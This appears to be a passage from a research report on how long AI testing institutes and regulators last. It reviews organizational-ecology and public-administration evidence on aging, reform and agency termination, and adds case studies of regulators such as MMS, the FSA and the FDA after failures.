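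They tested the theory on American beer makers, using a random-walk model in which performance could first improve and later decline. For 929 brewpubs, they estimated that the typical brewpub lost resources at first, began gaining them after 3.9 years and was losing them again after 12.6 years. For 553 microbreweries, the estimate of the later decline was close to zero and too imprecise to show whether one occurred. The brewpub result is suggestive, but allowing for obsolescence improved the model's fit only modestly. The brewpubs had also operated mostly between 1980 and 1997, so few can have been much older than 12.6 years.

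A testing institute resembles the high-risk fields on that list, since it needs scarce engineers, secure computers and tests that suit a particular kind of model. But drift in the theory means change in what the audience wants, and a public institute's audience is mainly the politicians who fund it. Technology can advance quickly while ministers remain content with last year's tests. A new government can also lose interest in an institute whose tests are excellent. The speed of AI progress is therefore a much better guide to how quickly an institute's methods may go out of date than to when anyone will close it.

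### Older firms that produce more

In a 2000 study, Jesper Sørensen and Toby Stuart examined performance rather than survival. They measured innovation by the patents of semiconductor and biotechnology firms, accounted for firm size, and treated age as a continuous variable instead of comparing newcomers with established firms. According to AcaWiki's summary of the study, *Aging, obsolescence, and organizational innovation*, they found strong support for all four of their hypotheses.

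Sørensen and Stuart found that older firms patented at a higher rate, but their patents cited the firms' own earlier patents more often, refined older areas of technology and had less influence on what other firms did next. They attributed this pattern to routines, which make a firm more productive but also keep it working on what it already knows. This is a problem in industries where the technology changes quickly.

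Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, and a firm may reasonably patent small improvements to a product that still sells. But the study is a reason not to judge an AI testing institute by its output. Its staff could publish more evaluations each year, and produce each one faster, by adapting tests they already had, so a count of reports would show steady improvement. Better measures would be the share of new tests that descended from the institute's old ones, and whether developers and other institutes still adopted the new tests.

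An institute that needs comparable results could keep a few old tests while building others from scratch, but the old tests stop being informative once every new model passes them.

### Is change itself dangerous?

An organization that falls out of step as it ages can try to change, but Hannan and Freeman warned in 1984 that changing core features is itself dangerous because it disrupts the reliability people value. A reorganized body loses some of the advantage of age and becomes more like a new one, with unfamiliar roles and uncertain outside support.

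Early tests partly supported the warning. *Organizational Inertia and Momentum* (Kelly and Amburgey, 1991) reviews a 1986 study of voluntary organizations in which those that changed their service area or sponsor had a higher risk of failure, while those that changed their goals or structure did not. The finding about goals fits poorly with the theory, which ranks stated goals as the hardest core feature to change. Organizations that replaced their chief executive, which the theory treats as a peripheral change, had a lower risk of failure.

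Kelly and Amburgey's study covered 136 US airlines from 1962 to 1985. The federal government controlled market entry and prices until deregulation took effect in October 1978. The study tracked four changes of strategy. An airline could widen or narrow what it carried (passengers, mail, parcels and freight), and its parent company could buy or sell subsidiaries.

The results contradicted the theory, as Kelly and Amburgey interpreted it, on two points. They expected deregulation to make changes of strategy more likely, but buying and selling subsidiaries became less common and the other changes didn't become more common. They also expected airlines that had changed more often to fail more often, but none of the four kinds of change had a statistically significant effect on failure.

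Both results are less damaging than they sound. Airlines that carry on as before after a huge change in their industry look rather inert, and Kelly and Amburgey themselves suggested redefining inertia as the continuation of past trends when the environment changes. They also did not count some of the most important responses to deregulation, including hub-and-spoke routes, frequent-flyer programs and new fare structures. The finding on failure rests on 62 failures and fewer than 100 recorded changes. Airlines sold off subsidiaries only ten times, for example, and the estimate of the effect was too imprecise to rule out a substantial increase in the risk of failure.

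The study did find that older airlines were less likely to make two of the four changes. Earlier studies of voluntary organizations and day care centers in Toronto had found that organizations became more likely to change as they aged. Kelly and Amburgey point out that those were new kinds of organization, whereas airlines were an old one. If that explains the difference, AI testing institutes may for now become more likely to change as they age, because this kind of organization is only a few years old.

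Airlines also tended to repeat the kinds of change they had made before. Kelly and Amburgey called this momentum, and it could help or harm an overseer. An institute that has replaced its tests several times probably finds the next replacement easier, but a ministry may also keep reorganizing its regulator out of habit.

Amburgey and Kelly returned to the subject with William Barnett in *Resetting The Clock* (1993), which followed 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years. This time, change did raise the risk of failure. The increase was immediate, then gradually shrank for newspapers that survived. A change also made further changes of the same type more likely, though this effect faded too. The consequences of a change depended on how old the newspaper was when it happened.

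The fading effect may explain why the airline study found no effect of change. That study used a running count of each airline's changes, so a change made fifteen years earlier weighed as much as one made the previous month. If the danger lasts only a few years, such a count would mostly hide it. Kelly and Amburgey's explanation, that organizations with experience of change develop routines for handling it, could also be true.

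Another possible explanation for the newspaper result is that newspapers already failing were the ones that tried something drastic. Many would then have closed soon after the change whether or not it disrupted anything. The survivors would have been the healthier ones, so the danger would have appeared to fade. The Finnish records are long and complete, but they can't rule this out because they don't show how desperate the owners were.

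In 1995, Barnett and Glenn Carroll proposed separating the content of a change, meaning what is different afterward, from the process of getting there. A newspaper that moves to a new readership might fail because the move was disruptive, even if it chose the right readers, or because the new readers don't want it. When a study finds no overall effect, as the airline study did, useful content may have offset a harmful process. A disruptive process would produce immediate harm that fades, as in Finland.

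The content of a change should matter most when the environment has shifted, as it had for the California savings and loan associations that Heather Haveman studied. According to Kelly and Amburgey, a 1990 draft of her study found that three kinds of core change raised the risk of failure and five had no effect. In the published 1992 article, Haveman was more favorable to change, concluding that it can improve performance and survival when it responds to an upheaval and builds on skills the organization already has. A regulator may find the second condition harder to meet. An institute that can test models for hacking ability can probably move on to testing autonomous agents, but its experience would help less with licensing companies.

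### Reorganizing while the environment moves

A calculation with invented hazards shows how these findings fit together. An unchanged body in a stable environment has a 4 percent chance of closing each year. If it reorganizes, its hazard jumps to 10 percent in the first year because of the disruption, then falls to 8.5, 7, 5.5 and finally 4 percent. In a moving environment, the unchanged body's hazard instead rises from 4 percent to 8, 12, 16 and 20 percent. The chance of surviving several years is the product of the chances of surviving each one, so for the reorganized body over five years it is

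$$0.90 \times 0.915 \times 0.93 \times 0.945 \times 0.96 \approx 0.69$$

| Chance of surviving to the end of | Unchanged, stable environment | Reorganized | Unchanged, moving environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 96% | 90% | 96% |
| Year 2 | 92% | 82% | 88% |
| Year 3 | 88% | 77% | 78% |
| Year 4 | 85% | 72% | 65% |
| Year 5 | 82% | 69% | 52% |

Reorganizing lowers an organization's five-year chance of survival from 82 to 69 percent in a stable environment but raises it from 52 to 69 percent in the moving environment. Even in the moving environment, though, an unchanged body is more likely to still exist for the first three years, so a government that reviewed its reform after two years would probably conclude that the reform was a mistake.

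With these numbers, reorganizing improves an organization's chance of surviving five years if its hazard would rise by more than 1.5 percentage points a year without the change. At exactly 1.5 points, the unchanged organization faces the same five annual hazards as the reorganized one, in reverse order, so their chances of surviving all five years are equal.

The example favors reform by assuming that the reorganized body stays suited to its environment for the rest of the period. Suppose instead that the reorganization suits it only to current conditions, and later changes add four points a year to its hazard, as they do for the unchanged body. The disruption still fades, but the hazards become 10, 12.5, 15, 17.5 and 20 percent, and the chance of surviving five years is only 44 percent, lower than if it had done nothing. To improve on doing nothing, the reform has to reduce the yearly addition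 from changing conditions from four points to about two and a half. So it isn't enough to reorganize once around today's technology. The new structure also has to be easier to change than the old one.

AI resembles the moving environment, but the main studies of change cover its continuous movement poorly. US airlines faced one deregulation on a known date, and an airline that adjusted well could then settle down. An AI overseer has no such date, because the length of cyber tasks that models can complete is doubling every few months. Le Mens and colleagues' theory does cover continuous drift, but their clearest evidence for it comes from brewpubs.

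Nobody has estimated any of these hazards for AI oversight bodies. It is unclear how much a reorganization would raise the risk of closure, whether the disruption would last for months or years, or whether falling behind the technology raises a public body's risk of closing at all. If ministers don't notice that an institute's tests are out of date, the institute remains in the first column of the table, where reorganizing only reduces its chance of survival. Its leaders would then have good reason not to reorganize, even if its tests were missing the most dangerous models.

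## How do government agencies end?

Most findings on how organizations age and change come from firms and voluntary groups, so they may not hold for government agencies, whose survival depends on politicians. *Explaining the survival of public organizations* (van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues, 2018) describes scholars' disagreement over whether they do. Many public administration scholars see agencies as protected monopolies, each assigned its work by law, with no rival offering the same service. Organizational ecologists argue that agencies compete for budgets and politicians' support. If the ecologists are right, selection also acts on agencies, but it favors those that keep politicians content.

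### How often agencies close

In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman tested the common belief that government agencies never die. He compared the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973 and found that only 27 of the 1923 agencies, about 15 percent, had ended. Spread evenly over the fifty years, that means about 0.3 percent of the surviving agencies ended each year.

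Kaufman admitted that his sample favored durable agencies. An agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 appears in neither of his lists, and the agencies on the 1923 list had already survived their riskiest years. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) tracks 63 organizations that the US government created between 1933 and 1936, during the New Deal. Of these, 54 percent lasted no more than 12 years, and a method like Kaufman's can miss them because they opened and closed between his two dates.

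Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, closed this gap by using the official *United States Government Manual* to list the agencies that the federal government created between 1946 and 1997, including those that had since disappeared. Of these 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the close of 1997.

The best figure for the share of agencies that had ended by 1997 is 59 percent, or 251 of 426. Lewis gives 62 percent and says that 38 percent were still operating, but the 175 survivors make up 41 percent. *Bureaucratic Deaths*, a summary published in Wilson Quarterly at the time, also gives 59 percent, as does Lewis (2004), *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, with a revised count of 250 out of 423. This figure isn't the chance that an agency will end within 51 years, because some of the agencies were only a year or two old in 1997.

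The hazard rate, or the share of agencies that end each year, allows a fairer comparison with Kaufman. Lewis's main statistical analysis covers 251 endings in 6,477 agency-years (one agency operating for one year). That is about 3.9 percent a year, roughly twelve times Kaufman's rate.

| Population | Ended | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies of 1923, followed to 1973 (Kaufman) | 27 | about 15% |
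| 426 US agencies created 1946–1997 (Lewis) | 251 | 59% |
| 63 New Deal organizations, followed to 2007 (Boin and colleagues) | 47 | 75% |
| 142 independent US agencies, 1933–2011 (van Witteloostuijn and colleagues) | 74 | 52% |

These shares also depend on what researchers count as an ending. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if the government eliminated it along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. In the second case, the staff and some of the work usually carried on. He did not count a change of name alone or the transfer of a whole agency to a larger one. Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues were stricter about what makes a new organization. When the National Archives moved into another agency in 1949 with a new name and added duties, Lewis recorded a new agency, but they recorded no break because the leader, staff and building stayed the same.

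Three science agencies in the Interior Department show the range of outcomes. Republicans promised in 1994 to abolish all three and won control of Congress that year. In 1995 they eliminated the Bureau of Mines, along with its jobs and most of its functions. They also ended the National Biological Service as a separate agency, but most of its staff and work moved to the third target, the US Geological Survey, which survived.

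The Biological Service is the more typical case. Lewis reports that when an agency ends, its functions almost always pass to new or existing agencies, because the federal government rarely gives up a function. Most of the 251 endings were therefore what this report calls replacements. Some were even victories for the agency's supporters. For example, the government eliminated four narcotics agencies when it created the Drug Enforcement Administration, a change that reflected a stronger commitment to the same work.

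A less reassuring precedent for AI testing institutes is the Office of Technology Assessment, which informed Congress about the effects of science and technology. It lasted from 1972 until 1995, when Republican leaders presented its closure as a way to save money. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) says that many Republicans also resented its expansion into subjects such as health care. Lewis's data include this office but leave out purely advisory bodies, research institutions and offices too small for the manual to list. Many AI testing institutes might therefore not have been included, and small advisory bodies could well be easier to close than the agencies he studied.

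### Political turnover

Lewis suspected that agencies end mainly because their opponents gain power. To test this, he used a Cox model, which estimates how much each circumstance multiplies the hazard rate without assuming how the rate changes with age. The hazard at age $t$ is

$$h(t) = h_0(t)\, e^{\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots}$$

where $h_0(t)$ is the baseline hazard, each $x$ records a circumstance (1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't) and each $\beta$ is that circumstance's estimated effect. A $\beta$ of zero leaves the hazard unchanged.

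An agency's risk of being terminated was about 67 percent higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when the agency was founded. The risk was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, since nobody in either branch was well placed to defend an agency the party disliked. Agencies Congress created by statute faced about half the risk of those the executive created on its own authority. The risk was roughly two and a half times as high in wartime, when presidents reshuffle the government.

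The most dangerous change is from full control by one party to full control by the other. Lewis's text puts the resulting increase in the hazard at 236 percent. But effects in a Cox model multiply, and his published estimates for a hostile House majority, a hostile president, unified government and the combination of all three give

$$e^{-0.14 + 0.41 + 0.56 + 0.75} = e^{1.58} \approx 4.9$$

That is nearly five times the hazard of termination for an agency under divided government whose founding party has lost neither the House nor the presidency. According to Lewis, agencies that go through such a reversal are about 20 percent less likely to survive ten years.

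This evidence avoids a weakness of the Finnish newspaper study, in which the papers that changed may already have been failing. Obscure federal agencies have almost no influence on who wins the presidency, so their own weaknesses can't easily explain why they close more often after an unfriendly president takes office.

Parties can agree that an agency has failed but disagree about the remedy. In 1950 and 1951, congressional investigators exposed outside influence on loans by the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender. Both parties criticized it, but Democrats mainly wanted to put it under a single administrator and tighten its rules, while Republicans called it part of an "influence racket" and wanted to abolish it.

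A change of party is a common danger to agencies, but they can also end while the party that created them is in power. Boin and colleagues found that 83 percent of the New Deal organizations that ended did so under a Democratic president and a Democratic Congress. Some had been set up to relieve poverty and unemployment during the Depression and lost their purpose when it ended.

British evidence points the same way and, unlike the American studies, includes a measure of performance. *The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2016) examined the survival of UK executive agencies, which carry out government work under a minister, from 1989 to 2012. It found that ministers ended agencies created by earlier ministers to distinguish themselves, and that heavy media attention reinforced this tendency. Agencies that did poorly against their official targets were no more likely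 to end than the others. Replacement agencies performed no better than the ones they replaced.

Official targets are a crude measure, and a minister might have good reasons for a closure that they don't capture. Still, the result is bad news for anyone who hopes that governments will weed out slow overseers and put faster ones in their place. If closures don't track performance, an institute's survival says little about the quality of its tests. And if successors are no better on average, a government that replaces an institute pays for the disruption without a reliable gain. (The study didn't measure how fast agencies adapted, so a successor could be quicker without scoring better on its targets.)

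### Why the risk rises and then falls

If political support decides whether an agency survives, its age might matter for different reasons than a firm's. The economist Anthony Downs, who wrote an influential 1967 book on bureaucracy, thought agencies become steadily safer as they build ties with the groups they serve. Other theorists argued that an agency is safest at its founding, when the coalition that created it is still in power, and grows more vulnerable as the coalition dissolves. Carpenter and Lewis proposed that the risk of termination first rises and then falls, because politicians need time to learn what they have created.

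In their model, a politician creates an agency without knowing how often it will bungle its work or defy its creators. Such events are rare, and the politician learns of them mostly through news reports and complaints. Closing the agency is expensive and practically irreversible. The politician does know how much trouble an average agency causes, and compares this one with that average. Starting from zero, the running score at age $t$ is

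$$S(t) = Z(t) - \lambda t$$

where $Z(t)$ is the total cost of the agency's failures and acts of defiance so far, and $\lambda$ is the cost per year of an average agency. The politician closes the agency the first time $S$ passes a threshold. This threshold is higher than the cost of closing the agency, because a politician who waits another year learns more and can still close it later, whereas one who closes it now can't change course.

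Suppose that each scandal adds 1 to an agency's score, that the score falls by 0.25 a year because an average agency has one scandal every four years, and that an agency closes when its score exceeds 2. An agency with scandals after one, two and three years has a score of 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 and closes. Another has scandals after four, eight and twelve years, so its score is 3 − 3 = 0 and it survives. A third has gone twelve years without a scandal, so its score is −3 and it would close only after six scandals in quick succession.

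No agency in this example can close before its third scandal, so the hazard starts at zero. It rises as the worst agencies reach their third scandal, then falls once most of them have closed, because good agencies may never have a third. The frail and sturdy agencies in the earlier example were sorted in a similar way, but here politicians do the sorting.

Carpenter and Lewis tested the prediction on Lewis's data after removing temporary agencies, two courts and a handful of other cases. Of the remaining 398 agencies, 227 (57 percent) had ended. A simple graph shows the hazard peaking at about five years. Two fitted curves put the peak between five and twelve years, and a year-by-year analysis puts it at two or five years. The article's abstract gives the peak as five years, while its conclusion gives twelve.

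The evidence that the hazard falls in later years is stronger than the evidence that it rises at first. In the year-by-year analysis, the hazard is clearly higher in year five than in several later years. It is also higher in year five than in year one, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the true hazards were equal. The fitted curves give stronger evidence of a rise. Together, the results are good evidence that an agency is not in most danger on its first day, but they don't reliably show which later year is the most dangerous.

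Carpenter and Lewis expect the risk of termination to peak later for agencies whose work is hard to observe. That probably includes agencies that test AI. If an institute misses a dangerous ability in a model, nobody may notice until someone uses it, and until then the institute looks as good as one that missed nothing.

The model also predicts that budget deficits protect agencies, because closing an agency costs money in the short run for severance, relocation and new arrangements to continue its work. Consistent with this, a federal budget balance about $100 billion higher was associated with a hazard of termination about 50% higher. The relationship weakened when Carpenter and Lewis accounted for the number of new agencies created each year, so part of it may reflect governments merging small agencies into large ones when they have money to spend.

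### Can legal protection keep an agency alive?

Legislators who expect to lose power can try to protect an agency by insulating it, which means giving it legal features, such as fixed terms for its leaders or independent funding, that shield it from the politicians above it. In his 2004 article, Lewis examined five features that limit a US president's influence over an agency: creation by statute, exemption from the president's power to reorganize the government, exemption from White House budget review, fixed terms for leaders, and a requirement that leaders come from both parties. He found that insulated agencies lasted significantly longer than others.

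Agencies with fixed terms and party balance last longer, but not because these features make them harder to abolish, as a statute is harder to repeal than an executive order. Lewis's explanation is that the features keep an agency's policies close to what Congress wants. The views of the typical member of Congress change slowly, while a new president may want something quite different from the last one. Congress therefore has less reason to abolish an agency that the president can't easily redirect. Lewis assumed this link between insulation from the president and policy because he had no measure of policy that worked across agencies, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

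Boin and colleagues found a more complicated pattern among the New Deal organizations, with the effects of some features reversing as organizations aged. Those led by a board or commission had a higher risk of ending at first, but a lower one after about six and a half years. Independence from existing departments was also associated with higher risk at first, then with lower risk after about five and a half years. Greater distance from the president was associated with lower risk only later by one measure, and only early on by another. The study covered 63 organizations, all from one unusual period, so these reversals could easily be peculiar to the sample. Still, they suggest that a feature that helps an established agency survive won't necessarily help a new one.

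It is also unclear how well insulation works outside the United States. In a two-party parliamentary system, an incoming government usually controls the legislature and can repeal its predecessor's protections. *Opening the Black Box of Administrative Reform* (Dommett and Skelcher, 2014) notes that parliamentary systems give more opportunity for agency reform. However, Greasley and Hanretty (2016) argue that British politicians who abolish an arm's-length agency gain control but lose some of their reputation for stable government. James and colleagues found that British agencies with more financial autonomy had some protection, which suggests that a source of income may protect an agency there more than a statute does.

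Lasting longer can both help and hurt an agency that oversees a fast-changing technology. Lewis worried that presidents would inherit a growing number of agencies they couldn't direct. Protections that stop a president from weakening an AI regulator would also stop a president from modernizing it.

### Crowding

Ecologists have another explanation for why agencies close, based on the number of agencies rather than the merits of any one. A town, for example, can support only so many restaurants. When there are few, another one does little harm and may even attract customers to the area, but past a certain number, each newcomer makes it more likely that some restaurant will fail. Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues asked whether the same is true of agencies that draw on one federal budget.

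One study followed 142 independent US agencies, meaning those outside the cabinet departments, from 1933 to 2011. Between 47 and 75 of them existed at any one time. An agency's risk of ending fell as the number of agencies rose to 66, but a 10 percent increase from there raised the risk by 19 percent. Agencies founded in years when many others existed also remained at higher risk afterward.

The climb is less certain than the fall. Its estimate is about 1.8 times its standard error, a little below the usual threshold of two. The count passed 66 in 1973 and never dropped back below it, so the effect of crowding is hard to separate from other changes in Washington after the early 1970s, although the analysis accounts for federal revenue and war.

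A follow-up analysis suggested that crowding harms an agency almost only after the president who founded it has left office. It implied that an increase from 70 to 75 agencies would then multiply the hazard by 23. That is hard to believe, because 88 percent of the observations come from after the founding president's term, yet the main model implies an increase of only about a third for all agencies together. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, because a young agency that has lost its patron has to compete for money before it has had time to build a reputation.

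### Does adapting help an agency survive?

Lewis counted endings but not reforms, so his data can't show whether governments replace agencies more often than they reform them. Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016) come closer to answering this in *Does organizational adaptation really matter?* For the same 142 independent agencies, they compared each year's mission statement in the government manual with the previous year's. They found one change in 1,029 of these comparisons and two or more, which they called major, in 153. Over the same period, 74 agencies ended. Major changes to stated missions were therefore about twice as common as endings, although 42 agencies never changed theirs.

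Boin and colleagues found that changing an agency's mission made no statistically detectable difference to its survival overall. They had expected it either to help, as many scholars of public administration believe, or to harm, as organizational ecologists predict. The timing of the change did matter, however. Agencies that changed their missions one year before Congress passed a law affecting them had about seven times the usual hazard of termination, and those that did so two years before had about four times the usual hazard. For agencies that changed their missions two years after such a law, the hazard was 88 percent lower than usual.

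This may be because an agency that changes without instructions draws attention to itself and seems to admit that something is wrong. But an agency's leaders may also rewrite its mission because they expect a hostile law, in which case the change would be a result of the danger rather than its cause. Similarly, an agency still operating two years after a new law has probably kept some support in Congress.

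The evidence also rests on few cases. Changes a year before a law appear in about 1 percent of the 4,885 yearly records, or roughly 50, and the published figures imply that only about five of those coincided with an ending. The evidence that changing after a law helps is even weaker. In the raw data, endings were about as common in years with such changes as in other years, and the benefit appears only when the model accounts for other changes, including those made in the same year as the law.

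A mission statement may also reveal little about what an agency does. AISI replaced its cyber tests within months without a new mission, so this study would have recorded no adaptation. The finding applies better to an institute that wants to move from testing models to, say, licensing them. Its leaders might increase its chances of survival by waiting for the legislature to act first, but that could mean waiting years while models outside its mandate spread.

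### What a short record can show

All these studies have to account for agencies that still existed when the data ended. An agency that opened in 1990 and was still operating in 1997 had lasted at least seven years, but its full lifespan was unknown. Statisticians call such an observation censored. In Lewis's data, 41 percent of all agencies and 48 percent of the 142 independent agencies were censored. Nearly all observations of AI testing institutes are censored because nearly all the institutes are still operating.

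When some agencies are still open, it is better to measure how often they close by dividing the number of closures by the total years all the agencies have operated. Suppose a government opens ten institutes, one closes after a year, another closes after two, and eight are still open after three. The ten institutes operated for 1 + 2 + 24 = 27 years in total and had two closures, so the closure rate, or hazard, is about 7.4 percent a year. If the hazard stayed constant, the average life would be 13.5 years. Averaging only the two that closed gives 1.5 years, and counting the other eight as three-year lives gives 2.7 years. Both figures are far too low, because the first ignores the survivors and the second treats them as if they had just closed.

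Even this method assumes that the future resembles the years already observed. Lewis pointed out that standard hazard models treat every surviving agency as certain to end eventually, though some may never end. As a check, he assumed that the agencies surviving in 1997 lasted another 10, 30, 50 or 100 years. The estimated effects of fixed features such as statutory creation became smaller but remained significant.

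With no closures at all, it is tempting to conclude that a group of institutes is safe. If each of ten similar bodies has a probability $p$ of closing within three years, and their fates are independent, the chance that none closes is $(1-p)^{10}$. The highest value of $p$ that still gives a clean record at least 5 percent of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

Ten institutes could all survive three years even if each had a 26 percent chance of closing in that time. That is about a 9.5 percent chance of closing each year, and at that rate 63 percent of them would close within ten years.

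| Similar bodies, none closed in three years | Highest closure probability still consistent with the record |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

The survival of all ten bodies for three years is too little evidence to tell whether agencies almost never end, as Kaufman found, or end more often, as Lewis found. Ten agencies would all survive that long about 91 percent of the time at Kaufman's termination rate and about 30 percent of the time at Lewis's, so the result would not be surprising under either.

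An agency's first three years are also unrepresentative if, as Carpenter and Lewis argue, the risk of termination peaks a few years later. The fates of similar institutes aren't independent either. One election can threaten every institute in a country, and a change in attitude among allied governments could threaten institutes in several countries at once. Ten institutes that share such risks provide less evidence than ten independent ones, so the true upper limit is higher than 26 percent.

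## After a regulatory failure, is the regulator reformed or replaced?

Six well-known cases, five American and one British, give some idea of what governments do when a regulator has visibly failed, which statistics on closures can't show. Governments broke up three of the regulators, strengthened two in place and closed one without arranging a successor. The successors of the three that were broken up kept most of the staff, laws and methods. The 1962 reform of the Food and Drug Administration probably changed the regulator's work more than any of the breakups did.

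### What carries over when a regulator splits

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of their income and regulated the safety of their drilling. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting the largest marine oil spill in US history. According to The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010), MMS had accepted a spill plan from BP that listed walruses among the Gulf's mammals and didn't discuss how to stop a deepwater blowout. Six years before the explosion, a consultant had reported that the device for sealing a runaway well might not work in deep water, but MMS had required no changes.

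Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the breakup of MMS 29 days after the explosion. One new office would collect revenue, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) would lease the seabed, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) would regulate drilling. Carrigan finds in *Reform in Real Time* that the order changed little in practice. The revenue staff already worked in Colorado, far from the offshore staff on the Gulf coast, and they became the new revenue office almost intact within five months. Separating leasing from safety took until October 2011. A task force listed 49 points at which the two bureaus would depend on each other. The bureaus continued to share a computer system and a New Orleans office. One senior official told auditors that staff there could still "walk down the hall" to settle problems with colleagues in the other bureau.

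The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both developed nuclear power and licensed reactors. Critics had long complained that promoting reactors made it lenient about safety, and during the energy crisis of the early 1970s the government also wanted one agency for all energy research. No single accident led to its end. President Ford signed the law that split the commission on 11 October 1974, and its two successors opened about three months later (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The statute abolished the commission, with its remaining functions "transferred or allowed to lapse" (OpenJurist, *42 USC 5814*). Nearly all the employees kept working, about 6,320 of them at the new research agency and 1,970 at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which went on licensing reactors under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The regulatory staff already had their own chain of command, because the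 AEC had put them under a separate director in 1961.

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised banks, insurers and markets. In September 2007 depositors queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, and the FSA later admitted in an audit that it had supervised the bank poorly. The government announced the FSA's abolition in June 2010 and completed it in April 2013, five and a half years after the bank run. Roughly 1,000 staff moved to a new authority inside the Bank of England. The rest stayed in the same company, which had begun in 1985 under an earlier name and which Parliament renamed the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Most of the FSA's rulebook also carried over.

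All three governments split their regulators mainly along existing divisions. The FSA, for example, had reorganized itself internally a year before its legal split. This fits the model of cascading change, in which a reorganization causes little disruption when few rules connect the parts it separates. The leasing and safety staff of MMS were not already divided, and their separation is the one that a later government reversed.

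On 10 July 2026 the Interior Department merged BOEM and BSEE into the Marine Minerals Administration. The department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* cites duplicate managers and computer systems, and notes that the two bureaus already shared premises in New Orleans, Camarillo and Anchorage. That sharing had kept the split from disrupting work, and the department now used it as a reason to end the split. Again, all staff, powers and regulations carried over, and revenue collection stayed separate. Senior Democrats thought the merger could weaken oversight, according to Northey and Stevenson (2026) in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*. Some people who had investigated the regulator after the spill also warned that safety could suffer, Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*.

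Staffing may matter more than the merger, because an order that transfers every function and employee doesn't replace the people who have already left. The two bureaus had about 1,500 full-time employees under the Biden administration and about 1,000 by April 2026, according to Saving Seafood (2026), just as they were taking on a new seabed mining industry.

### Two reforms and a closure

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Flight-control software that relied on a single sensor pushed down the noses of two of the planes, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In December 2020, Congress passed a reform that required the FAA to approve the individual employees whom manufacturers chose for delegated certification work, and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.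 The reform left the FAA, its staff and the practice of delegation in place.

Replacing the FAA would have been hard because it also runs air traffic control, which can't pause for a reorganization. Much of the blame also fell on Boeing, which admitted in January 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the 737 MAX's flight-control software.

Unlike the others in this group, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had mostly succeeded. Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mainly in Europe. An American company applied to sell it in September 1960. Under a 1938 law, the application would have taken effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected, but FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for more evidence until the danger became known. The scandal in the United States was that the drug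 had come so close to approval and that the company had meanwhile distributed it to more than a thousand doctors as an experimental product.

The Washington Post published Kelsey's story in July 1962, and President Kennedy signed a new law twelve weeks later. The law required companies to prove through controlled studies that a drug worked, and to wait for the FDA's approval. The FDA also began to review the drugs it had cleared since 1938 for safety alone. By 1984 it had dealt with about 3,400 products and judged more than 1,000 of them ineffective. The FDA kept its name, legal existence and staff, but changed what it required of drug companies.

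The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, had not had a comparable failure. Congress stopped funding it in 1995 but never repealed the statute that created it, so it still exists in law. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), later began to write technology assessments and set up a dedicated team for them in 2019. A researcher classifying the case in 2000 would have recorded a termination without a successor, but a researcher today might call it a replacement after a gap of many years.

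| Body | Legal basis | Staff | Mandate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | Abolished | Nearly all moved to two agencies | Divided | Carried over |
| Minerals Management Service | Ended by order | Moved to three bodies | Divided | Carried over, then grew |
| Financial Services Authority | Same company, new name | Most stayed, about 1,000 moved | Divided | Carried over, with additions |
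| Federal Aviation Administration | Continued | Stayed | Much the same | Grew |
| Food and Drug Administration | Continued | Stayed | Widened to effectiveness | Grew greatly |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Still in force | All left | Lapsed, partly revived at GAO | Lapsed |

Legal continuity is a misleading test of survival in two of the six cases. By that measure, the FSA survived, which is at least half true, and so did the Office of Technology Assessment, which is clearly wrong.

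### What blame makes possible

Before the oil spill, members of Congress had introduced several bills to reorganize MMS, mostly because it was bad at collecting royalties. Carrigan notes that none of them would have broken it up, and that one would have merged it with the government's onshore oil and gas program. After the spill, only one of six new bills kept MMS's three functions in one organization. Politicians could no longer defend the merger, because it is hard to argue for giving an agency more authority when the public believes it has misused the authority it has.

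A breakup, by contrast, looked decisive, followed precedents in Norway and the UK, and needed only the secretary's signature. It also suited a short period of public attention. *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* published 20 articles mentioning offshore oil or gas in March 2010 and over 200 in May, but by August coverage had fallen most of the way back to its March level. In March 2010, the share of Americans who put economic growth ahead of the environment was 15 percentage points larger than the share with the opposite priority. A year later, after the worst marine spill in the country's history, the gap had widened to 18 points.

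Carrigan sees a benefit in how little the breakup changed, whether or not anyone intended it. It committed the government to nothing that people would regret once they had calmed down, and it left room for the older reform plans. This reading is generous, because a gesture that satisfies the public can just as easily use up the one period in which a serious reform could pass.

Public opinion can also protect a regulator. Kelsey was a national heroine by August 1962, so it was natural to conclude that the FDA needed a stronger law.

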